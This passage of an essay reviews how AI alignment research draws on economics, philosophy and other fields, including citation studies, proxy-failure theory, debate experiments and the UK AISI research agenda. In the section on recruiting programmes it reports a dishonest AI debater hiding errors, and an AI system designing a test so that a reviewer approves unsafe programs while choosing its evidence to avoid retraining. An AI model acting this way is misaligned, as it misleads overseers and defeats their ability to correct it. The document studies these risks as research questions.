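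That figure is less extreme than it sounds, because a paper could cite the other field in passing and still count as disengaged. Among ethics papers, 25% referred to the other field at least once, as did 40% of safety papers. The ratings are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings.

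The fields engaged with each other most often on value alignment. Reward modelling was a topic in 25% of the papers that tried to bridge the fields and 38% of those that attacked the other field, but only 10% of disengaged papers. Robustness to attack was a topic in 20% of disengaged papers and none of the 59 bridging papers. An average over all of AI safety may therefore understate how much alignment researchers and other fields engage with each other on the problems they share.

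Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 conference papers using a language model and a definition of each field instead of keywords. They report that 78% of ethics papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 11% of safety papers. But they had defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so much of this difference follows from the definition.

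### Citations to economics and philosophy

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much alignment research draws on economics, though it counts ideas rather than citations. It reviews 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 87% used some form of utility maximisation and 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues trace both practices to economic theory. They also found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values.

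On this evidence, alignment researchers use economists' ideas constantly, whether or not they cite economists. But the sample favours that result, because Smart and colleagues searched for work that cited four influential papers on training language models and other systems with human preferences. Such training usually maximises a learned reward, so it counts as utility maximisation almost automatically. Researchers can also use utility maximisation without having read the economics literature on when incentives should be weak.

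Older studies count citations in wider fields. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, traced 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers on language processing published up to 2022. Computer science received 81.8% of the citations, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8%, psychology 2.6% and sociology 1.0%. No other discipline received more than sociology, so economics and philosophy each received at most 1%. That limit is close to philosophy's share of the papers in the database, about 0.8%, but well below economics' share of about 2.9%.

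Natural language processing has also become more insular. About 54% of its citations went to computer science in 1990, and 83% did in 2020. Citations to other language-processing papers rose from 5% of the total in 1980 to 40% in 2020, although that is close to the average for all disciplines. Wahle and colleagues suggest that outside ideas may arrive through intermediaries. For example, a researcher who uses Double Q-learning can cite van Hasselt, who cited economists, without citing the economists directly.

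Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, found that early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, whereas modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. A co-author's summary, *evolution of AI*, adds that modern researchers rely less on psychology and cognitive science than they used to. These results describe AI as a whole, the field in which alignment research developed. Safety research would have had little effect on them, because the study covers AI since 1950 and Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, date the rapid growth of safety research to 2015.

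*Inside Job or Deep Impact?* (Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues, 2017) counted citations between economics and sixteen other disciplines from 1970 to 2015. Economists had historically been the least outward-looking social scientists, but they were citing other social sciences more, and computer scientists were citing economists more. The study did not include philosophy. It also identified each discipline by its journals, so it misses most of the conference papers that machine learning researchers publish.

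Researchers who often cite another field may still have read only a small part of it. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) covers research on making AI systems' decisions understandable. In that field, 32% of computer scientists' citations of philosophy went to a short list of papers.

### Whether vocabulary is the barrier

According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, the main barrier to interdisciplinary cooperation is translating ideas between domains. This is a judgement, but other researchers have tried to measure how far vocabulary separates fields.

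*Finding Cultural Holes* (Vilhena, Foster and colleagues, 2014) uses information theory to measure how efficiently one field communicates with another. An efficient code gives short labels to common phrases and long labels to rare ones. If writers in one field use three phrases 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, the best code for them needs an average of 1.5 binary digits per phrase. If readers in another field expect those phrases 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, their code needs an average of 1.75 digits per phrase for the same writing. Communication from the first field to the second is therefore 1.5/1.75, or 86%, efficient.

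A study of papers in the digital library JSTOR found that communication between fields becomes less efficient as they get further apart in the citation network, and that efficiency falls faster for some fields than others. The ecological sciences were "balkanized by jargon", while the social sciences were relatively integrated. This doesn't establish that jargon keeps people apart, because people who rarely talk to each other also develop different words. *Bridging Cultural Holes in Organizations*, a study of workplaces, found that contact and vocabulary shape each other.

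The measure also compares phrases rather than meanings. If machine learning papers call a problem "reward hacking" and economics papers call it "multitask incentive distortion", the measured gap between the fields would widen even where their models overlap. Their shared use of the word "agent" would misleadingly narrow it.

Alejandro Martínez and Stefano Mammola reported in 2021 that papers about caves received fewer citations if their titles and abstracts contained more jargon. Papers with more jargon may have narrower subjects, which would reduce citations anyway. The result concerns citations in general, not specifically those from other disciplines.

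Computer scientists' citations to economics are some evidence that vocabulary isn't the main barrier between the fields. Angrist and colleagues found that many disciplines had shifted towards citing economists' empirical papers, but computer scientists mostly cited theory. Theory isn't the part of economics with the least jargon, but it uses mathematics that computer scientists already know, so a shared method may matter more than shared words.

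### Methods, publishing and incentives

Differences in method could also explain why researchers don't use some work from other fields. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. A researcher who needs a score for a new model can't get one directly from a philosopher's argument or a factory experiment, even if the argument or experiment identifies a flaw in the score.

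Economists and machine learning researchers also publish at different speeds. The factory experiment took five years to get from working paper to journal, while the main machine learning conferences publish new papers every year. The ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's study accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. By their classification, the number on safety rose from about 35 to about 1,300. Researchers who try to keep up with these papers have less time to read older economics articles.

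Commercial incentives may add to the separation between the fields. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers cited more recent work than unfunded papers did, and disproportionately cited other industry-funded papers. But this preference for industry-funded papers was only about 2%, and industry funded only about a tenth of papers between 2018 and 2022, so it probably explains little of the separation. Frank, in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, notes that industrial laboratories have overtaken universities as the hubs of AI research. That could reduce chance contact with economists and philosophers, although his citation data can't show whether it has.

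These explanations are compatible, and none of the studies tests them against one another. A test would need to compare papers that differ in vocabulary but are similar in method, age and place of publication.

### Why citation counts can't reveal a lost result

Researchers may have good reasons not to cite a neighbouring field. *Alignment Gaps*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that alignment researchers overlook work on formal argumentation and computational social choice, though its author calls this claim an "informed guess". A commenter replied that this complaint is sometimes like asking why a paper on human psychology doesn't cite one on mice.

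Citation totals are also too coarse to show whether researchers find the results they need from other fields. Suppose 1,000 alignment papers have 40 references each, and ten of the papers need a result from economics. If all ten cite it, those citations make up 0.025% of the 40,000 references, so economics' share would be almost the same if none of the ten cited it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when fields don't engage with each other, researchers in one may rediscover ideas that the other already has. They didn't count rediscoveries, and their ratings couldn't have identified them, because two papers can prove the same theorem without either mentioning the other's field.

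## What attempts to connect the fields have produced

Some people have tried to apply results from one field in another, and their work is easier to check than citation totals. They may have corrected an error, found a new use for an old theorem, built a better algorithm or collected new data, or they may have only introduced new names.

### A general theory of proxy failure

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024), John, Caldwell and colleagues argue that Goodhart's law, Campbell's law, reward tampering and many similar ideas describe one phenomenon, which they call proxy failure. They open with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid residents for each rat tail they handed in. Rats without tails soon appeared around the city, and some residents bred rats for the money. When the payments stopped, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

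In the theory, a regulator with a goal rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for that goal. The agents don't have to be people or intend anything, as the three main domains show.

| Domain | Regulator | Agents | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | brain circuits that rank possible actions | competing representations of actions | dopamine signals | the person's well-being |
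| Economics | managers | employees | performance indicators | the company's profit or mission |
| Ecology | females choosing a mate | displaying males | red colouring | a healthy mate |

In each domain, something can raise the proxy without serving the goal. Addictive drugs act on dopamine signals directly. One American company based typists' pay on keystrokes, and typists there apparently tapped the same key through their lunch break. Some male fish make a substitute for the red pigment that females seem to treat as a sign of health.

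John and colleagues propose that pressure towards proxy failure arises under two conditions. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, and the system must be complex enough that some ways of raising either the proxy or the goal don't raise the other equally.

These conditions show where problems may arise, but not whether a particular incentive will help. Both hold in every row of the earlier table of bonuses, yet the best bonus fell to zero as the tasks competed more strongly. The general theory leaves out how strongly the tasks compete, which the economists' formula includes.

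John and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure doesn't always lead to failure, and that nobody has rigorously tested their hypothesis that more complex systems fail more. They also argue that competition limits the damage, since a company whose bonuses stray too far from profit will go bankrupt. They contrast this with a Soviet factory that made one gigantic nail to meet a target set by weight, a story they call apocryphal.

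The article does bring together two literatures that had rarely been connected, citing both Baker's work on incentives and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about neglected features. But it doesn't derive either result from the other or combine them into a new one, and it leaves a full analysis of AI to others. Neth's revision of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions is much narrower, but it corrected a specific mistake.

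### Disputes about goals and agents

The journal published the article with 20 commentaries by 35 authors. The philosopher Tuomas Pernu objected that words such as "goal" and "agent" are misleading in a theory meant to cover more than intentional behaviour. Someone has to decide what counts as failure, and a drug that ruins a person's plans may be a success if judged by its effect on the dopamine system. Pernu proposed borrowing from control engineering and describing proxy failure as two adaptive systems adjusting to each other.

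Jonathan Bartlett, a theoretical biologist, had nearly the opposite complaint, that John and colleagues relied too heavily on natural selection and confused it with deliberate choice. A person can choose a step because of where it will lead, but natural selection can't favour a trait for its future usefulness. Bartlett also wanted an objective way to identify a system's goals, so that researchers couldn't invent goals to suit each case.

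In their reply, John and colleagues say that no goal is the correct one, and that a claim of proxy failure always depends on which regulator, goal and agents the analyst picks. They add that using engineers' language doesn't avoid the problem, because the target state of a control system is itself a goal.

The reply answers Pernu better than it answers Bartlett. If analysts can choose the goal after seeing the outcome, they can find a failure almost anywhere, so a fair test would have to fix the goal in advance. That is much easier when a developer trains an AI system for a stated purpose than in cases of value capture, where the person's own goal has changed. The commentator George Ainslie noted that a proxy can become a goal, and John and colleagues agreed, giving money as an example. Whether such a change counts as a failure depends on whether the analyst still applies the old goal.

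In the same exchange, several commentators applied the term to proxies that were poor from the start. John and colleagues now call these open failures, and use "closed" for proxies that get worse because people optimise them. Relying more on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse. The manager choosing among ten projects faces an open failure, because the choice doesn't affect the analyst's errors, and should still pick the highest estimate. If sponsors inflate their figures to get their projects chosen, the failure is closed. The original article had blurred this distinction by attributing the optimizer's curse and gaming to the same general mechanism.

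The effort to unite many names also added a few synonyms, because commentators contributed four more terms. One was "predatory proxy", for a proxy that replaces the goal. According to the reply, this matches "goal displacement", which Merton described in 1940.

### Surveys that translate between fields

Rawat and Rust's survey of dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning can be more exact because its subject is narrower. Part of the survey translates terms between the two fields. Rawat and Rust explain that a "policy" in economics is something a government does, such as a tax, while in reinforcement learning it is a rule for choosing actions. Economists also distinguish structural models, which infer preferences, from reduced-form models, which only summarise behaviour. Rawat and Rust match this to the distinction in machine learning between inverse reinforcement learning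 and imitation learning.

A translation like this makes a warning from one field useful in another. Denmark's tax on new cars had varied so little that a summary of past purchases couldn't show what a much lower tax would do. A system that only imitates people has the same weakness when its environment changes in a way the recorded behaviour didn't cover.

The survey also pairs a problem from one field with a remedy from the other. Researchers often judge estimated values by how nearly they satisfy the Bellman equation, but machine learning researchers showed in 2022 that this test can mislead. For example, if every value is too high by 100 and the discount factor is 0.99, the equation is off by only 1. Rawat and Rust cite 2025 work by Nguyen on the economists' models, in which the error in one reference state is subtracted from the error in every other. This removes any error common to all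 the states, which is harmless because such an error never affects which action is best. Nguyen found that the method gives more accurate decision rules.

In their survey of human feedback, Halpern and colleagues list three uses for social choice theory: identifying the voting rule implicit in a training method, proving where that rule fails, and supplying alternatives. Each use had already produced theorems, and the third had also produced new training methods. They also trace who proved each result, which makes it easier for later authors to credit the right people.

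Both surveys mostly organise other people's work, and they appeared in June and August 2026, too recently to have had much effect. They are more successful than the general theory because each compares models with the same mathematical parts, so a reader can check the translation line by line.

### Programmes that recruit from other fields

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell asked social scientists to help test debate, a method Irving had proposed for training AI systems. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner. Whether this favours the truth depends on how well people judge arguments. Language models at the time were too weak to debate, so Irving and Askell suggested experiments with people as the debaters, which required skill in designing experiments rather than in machine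 learning.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on experiments of this kind in 2020. They found that a dishonest debater could give a long argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate, so the honest debater could not refute it. In 2025 Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras published a new form of debate designed to deal with this problem, and their proof relies on further assumptions.

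Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) separately collected a dataset of debates between people about reading-comprehension questions. Judges who couldn't see the passage chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be lying. Experiments on people had therefore exposed a flaw in an alignment proposal and measured one of its benefits. This supports Irving and Askell's case for such experiments, but it is weaker evidence for recruiting social scientists because Barnes and Christiano were AI researchers.

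Irving later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Its Alignment Project is the largest of these programmes. The government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, offered grants typically of £50,000 to £1 million. The fund began at £15 million and, according to UK AISI, grew to more than £27 million, with backers including governments, charities, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute says it deliberately chose research areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates.

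UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists results that the institute would like economists to adapt, and explains where the results' assumptions may fail. One is a 2015 theorem by Gabriel Carroll about an employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do. Suppose the employer knows one method that yields $1,000 on average and costs the worker the equivalent of $250 in effort. If the worker gets half of whatever they produce, that method leaves them $250 better off on average. They will use a method the employer doesn't know about only if it is at least as good for them, so it must yield at least $500 on average, of which the employer keeps half. Carroll proved that no other kind of contract guarantees the employer more than the best contract that pays the worker a fixed share of output.

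The theorem assumes that nothing the worker does can cause a severe loss. With a half share, the miner in the earlier example would still use the explosives, leaving the owner $9,000 worse off. UK AISI doesn't want to assume that an AI system can't take such actions, so it asks which arrangement would be best when they are possible.

The agenda also includes Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 model of persuasion, in which one party decides what evidence another will see. Their courtroom example also applies to software. Suppose 30% of the programs an AI system writes are safe, and a reviewer approves a program only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without any evidence, the reviewer approves nothing. A system that benefits from approvals could propose a test that passes every safe program and three in seven unsafe ones. Then 60% of programs pass, and the reviewer approves them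 all because half are safe. The other half are unsafe, even though the reviewer knows exactly how the test works and has made no error.

If the reviewer could require a test that only one in ten unsafe programs passes, 37% of programs would pass and 81% of those would be safe. UK AISI asks whether limiting what a system may send could extract more information from one known to be deceptive. It also notes that, unlike in the economists' setting, a developer can retrain the system after seeing what it did. A system that understands this may choose its evidence to avoid being changed.

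These are good questions because each identifies the assumption that needs work, but they remain unanswered. UK AISI has described 60 funded projects. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who helped develop the theory of information design, are modelling how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time and what its memory should retain. The description gives the project's aims but no findings. UK AISI had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but it now considers a similar programme that year unlikely and promises other academic grants, according to its *The Alignment Project*.

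Since 2022, the PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has paired researchers from fields such as neuroscience, economics and philosophy with mentors in AI safety. Its best-known output is a 2024 study by Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues, who trained a small language model on sequences from a process with three hidden states. According to a theory from physics about what an ideal predictor must keep track of, such a predictor's beliefs about the current state, plotted as points in a triangle, should form a fractal. The team found that pattern in the model's internal activity.

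This borrowing succeeded, since the physics predicted something that nobody had looked for in such a model. But the idea came from physics rather than economics or philosophy, and the work had begun under another grant before Shai joined PIBBSS, so it can't be credited entirely to the programme. The organisers' review of their first year relied largely on reports from fellows and mentors, which can't show what they would have done without the programme.

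### Searching for results under other names

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that a useful result can lie in two literatures that nobody has read together. One group of medical papers reported that people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes blood vessels in the fingers close up, often have unusually thick blood and sticky platelets. Another reported that fish oil thins the blood and makes platelets less sticky. Hardly anyone had cited the two groups together when Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

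In 1989, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a trial of 32 patients. Among those who had Raynaud's without an underlying disease, cold no longer brought on an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease didn't benefit. The result favours Swanson's suggestion but isn't conclusive. If fish oil did nothing and six of those 20 patients were going to improve anyway, at least five of the six would be in the fish-oil group by chance about 12% of the time.

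Swanson's method needs a linking concept that both literatures describe in similar words, such as the thickness of blood. It would work less well for economics and machine learning, which often use different words for the same idea.

Wulff and Mata placed questionnaire items in a semantic space using text embeddings, which don't require exact matches. The embeddings could also predict how strongly people's answers to different measures would correlate, and automatically flag possible jingle and jangle fallacies.

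*semanticfa* (2026), a software package that draws on their work, shows how such a check works. For each pair of questionnaires, it calculates two similarities, one between their names and one between the average positions of their questions. Suppose "grit" and "conscientiousness" score 0.5 for their names and 0.9 for their questions. The gap of 0.4 exceeds the package's threshold of 0.2, which suggests one trait with two names. If the names were instead much more similar than the questions, that would suggest a jingle.

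The threshold for declaring a fallacy is a weak point. According to *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026), Wulff and Mata's results for 459 questionnaires looked plausible, but their threshold was largely arbitrary. When *semanticfa*'s developers tried their check on five personality scales, it flagged nothing. They explain that all the similarities were close to the top of their range, where a gap of 0.2 is hard to reach, so the clean result is weak evidence that the scales were distinct.

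Psychologists can at least check such a tool against people's responses. *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales From Text* describes a model that predicts how answers to survey questions will correlate from the wording alone, and tests its predictions on real responses. Researchers often skip such checks or do them only partly. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) examined 17 influential papers that proposed computational measures of social concepts. Only one fully checked its measure against an independent one, while 12 did so partly and four not at all. The paper also warns that different quantities may be given the same label, which it calls the jangle fallacy but is usually called the jingle fallacy.

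Checking whether "reward hacking" and "multitask incentive distortion" describe the same problem takes a derivation, because they aren't questionnaires that a thousand people can fill in and whose answers can be correlated. Similar wording is a poor substitute for a derivation. For example, an embedding would probably put the two versions of the optimizer's curse close together, since their definitions differ by a few words, but they gave different answers for the manager's projects. Wulff and Mata themselves say that progress requires expert deliberation as well as automation.

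Language models can now read the papers they find. In October 2025 the mathematicians Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney queried OpenAI's GPT-5 thousands of times about problems posed by Paul Erdős. They found published solutions to ten that a well-known website listed as open, and significant partial progress on 11 others. For one of those 11, a later paper had corrected an error in Erdős's own argument. An OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved the ten problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, called this a dramatic misrepresentation, explaining that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

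In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind applied its Gemini model to 700 problems that the website still listed as open. It settled 13, eight by finding existing solutions and five with apparently new proofs. The team concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. It also warned that a model may reproduce a proof from its training data without anyone recognising the source, which would duplicate an existing result.

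These searches are the clearest success of the four approaches because anyone can verify the corrections they produced. But they stayed within mathematics, where a problem and its solution usually concern the same precisely defined objects. Someone who finds a promising theorem in economics, such as Carroll's, still has to check whether its assumptions hold for a trained model.

### What a controlled test would need

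A fair test of bridging would start with questions in one field that experts know are answered by a result in another. It would need false matches too, such as the two different conditions that are both called independence of irrelevant alternatives, because otherwise a tool that declared everything a match would get full marks. The organisers would randomly give some teams an outside collaborator or a search tool, and give the others the same time and money to spend within their own field. Judges who didn't know which teams had help would decide whether each had found the result and used it correctly. If the test involved language models, the matches would have to be unpublished, because otherwise a model might reproduce them from its training data.

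If 10% of teams succeeded without help and 30% with it, such a test would need about 60 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of about 120 teams is twice the number of projects UK AISI has funded.

No test like this appears to exist for alignment research. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned researchers at Harvard Medical School to rooms for 90-minute sessions about a grant competition. Two researchers who had been in the same room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. Jacqueline Lane and colleagues (2021) followed the participants' publications for six years. Researchers who had met and had some interests in common later wrote more papers together, but those from the same field cited each other less. Neither study checked whether a result from one field had solved a problem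 in another.
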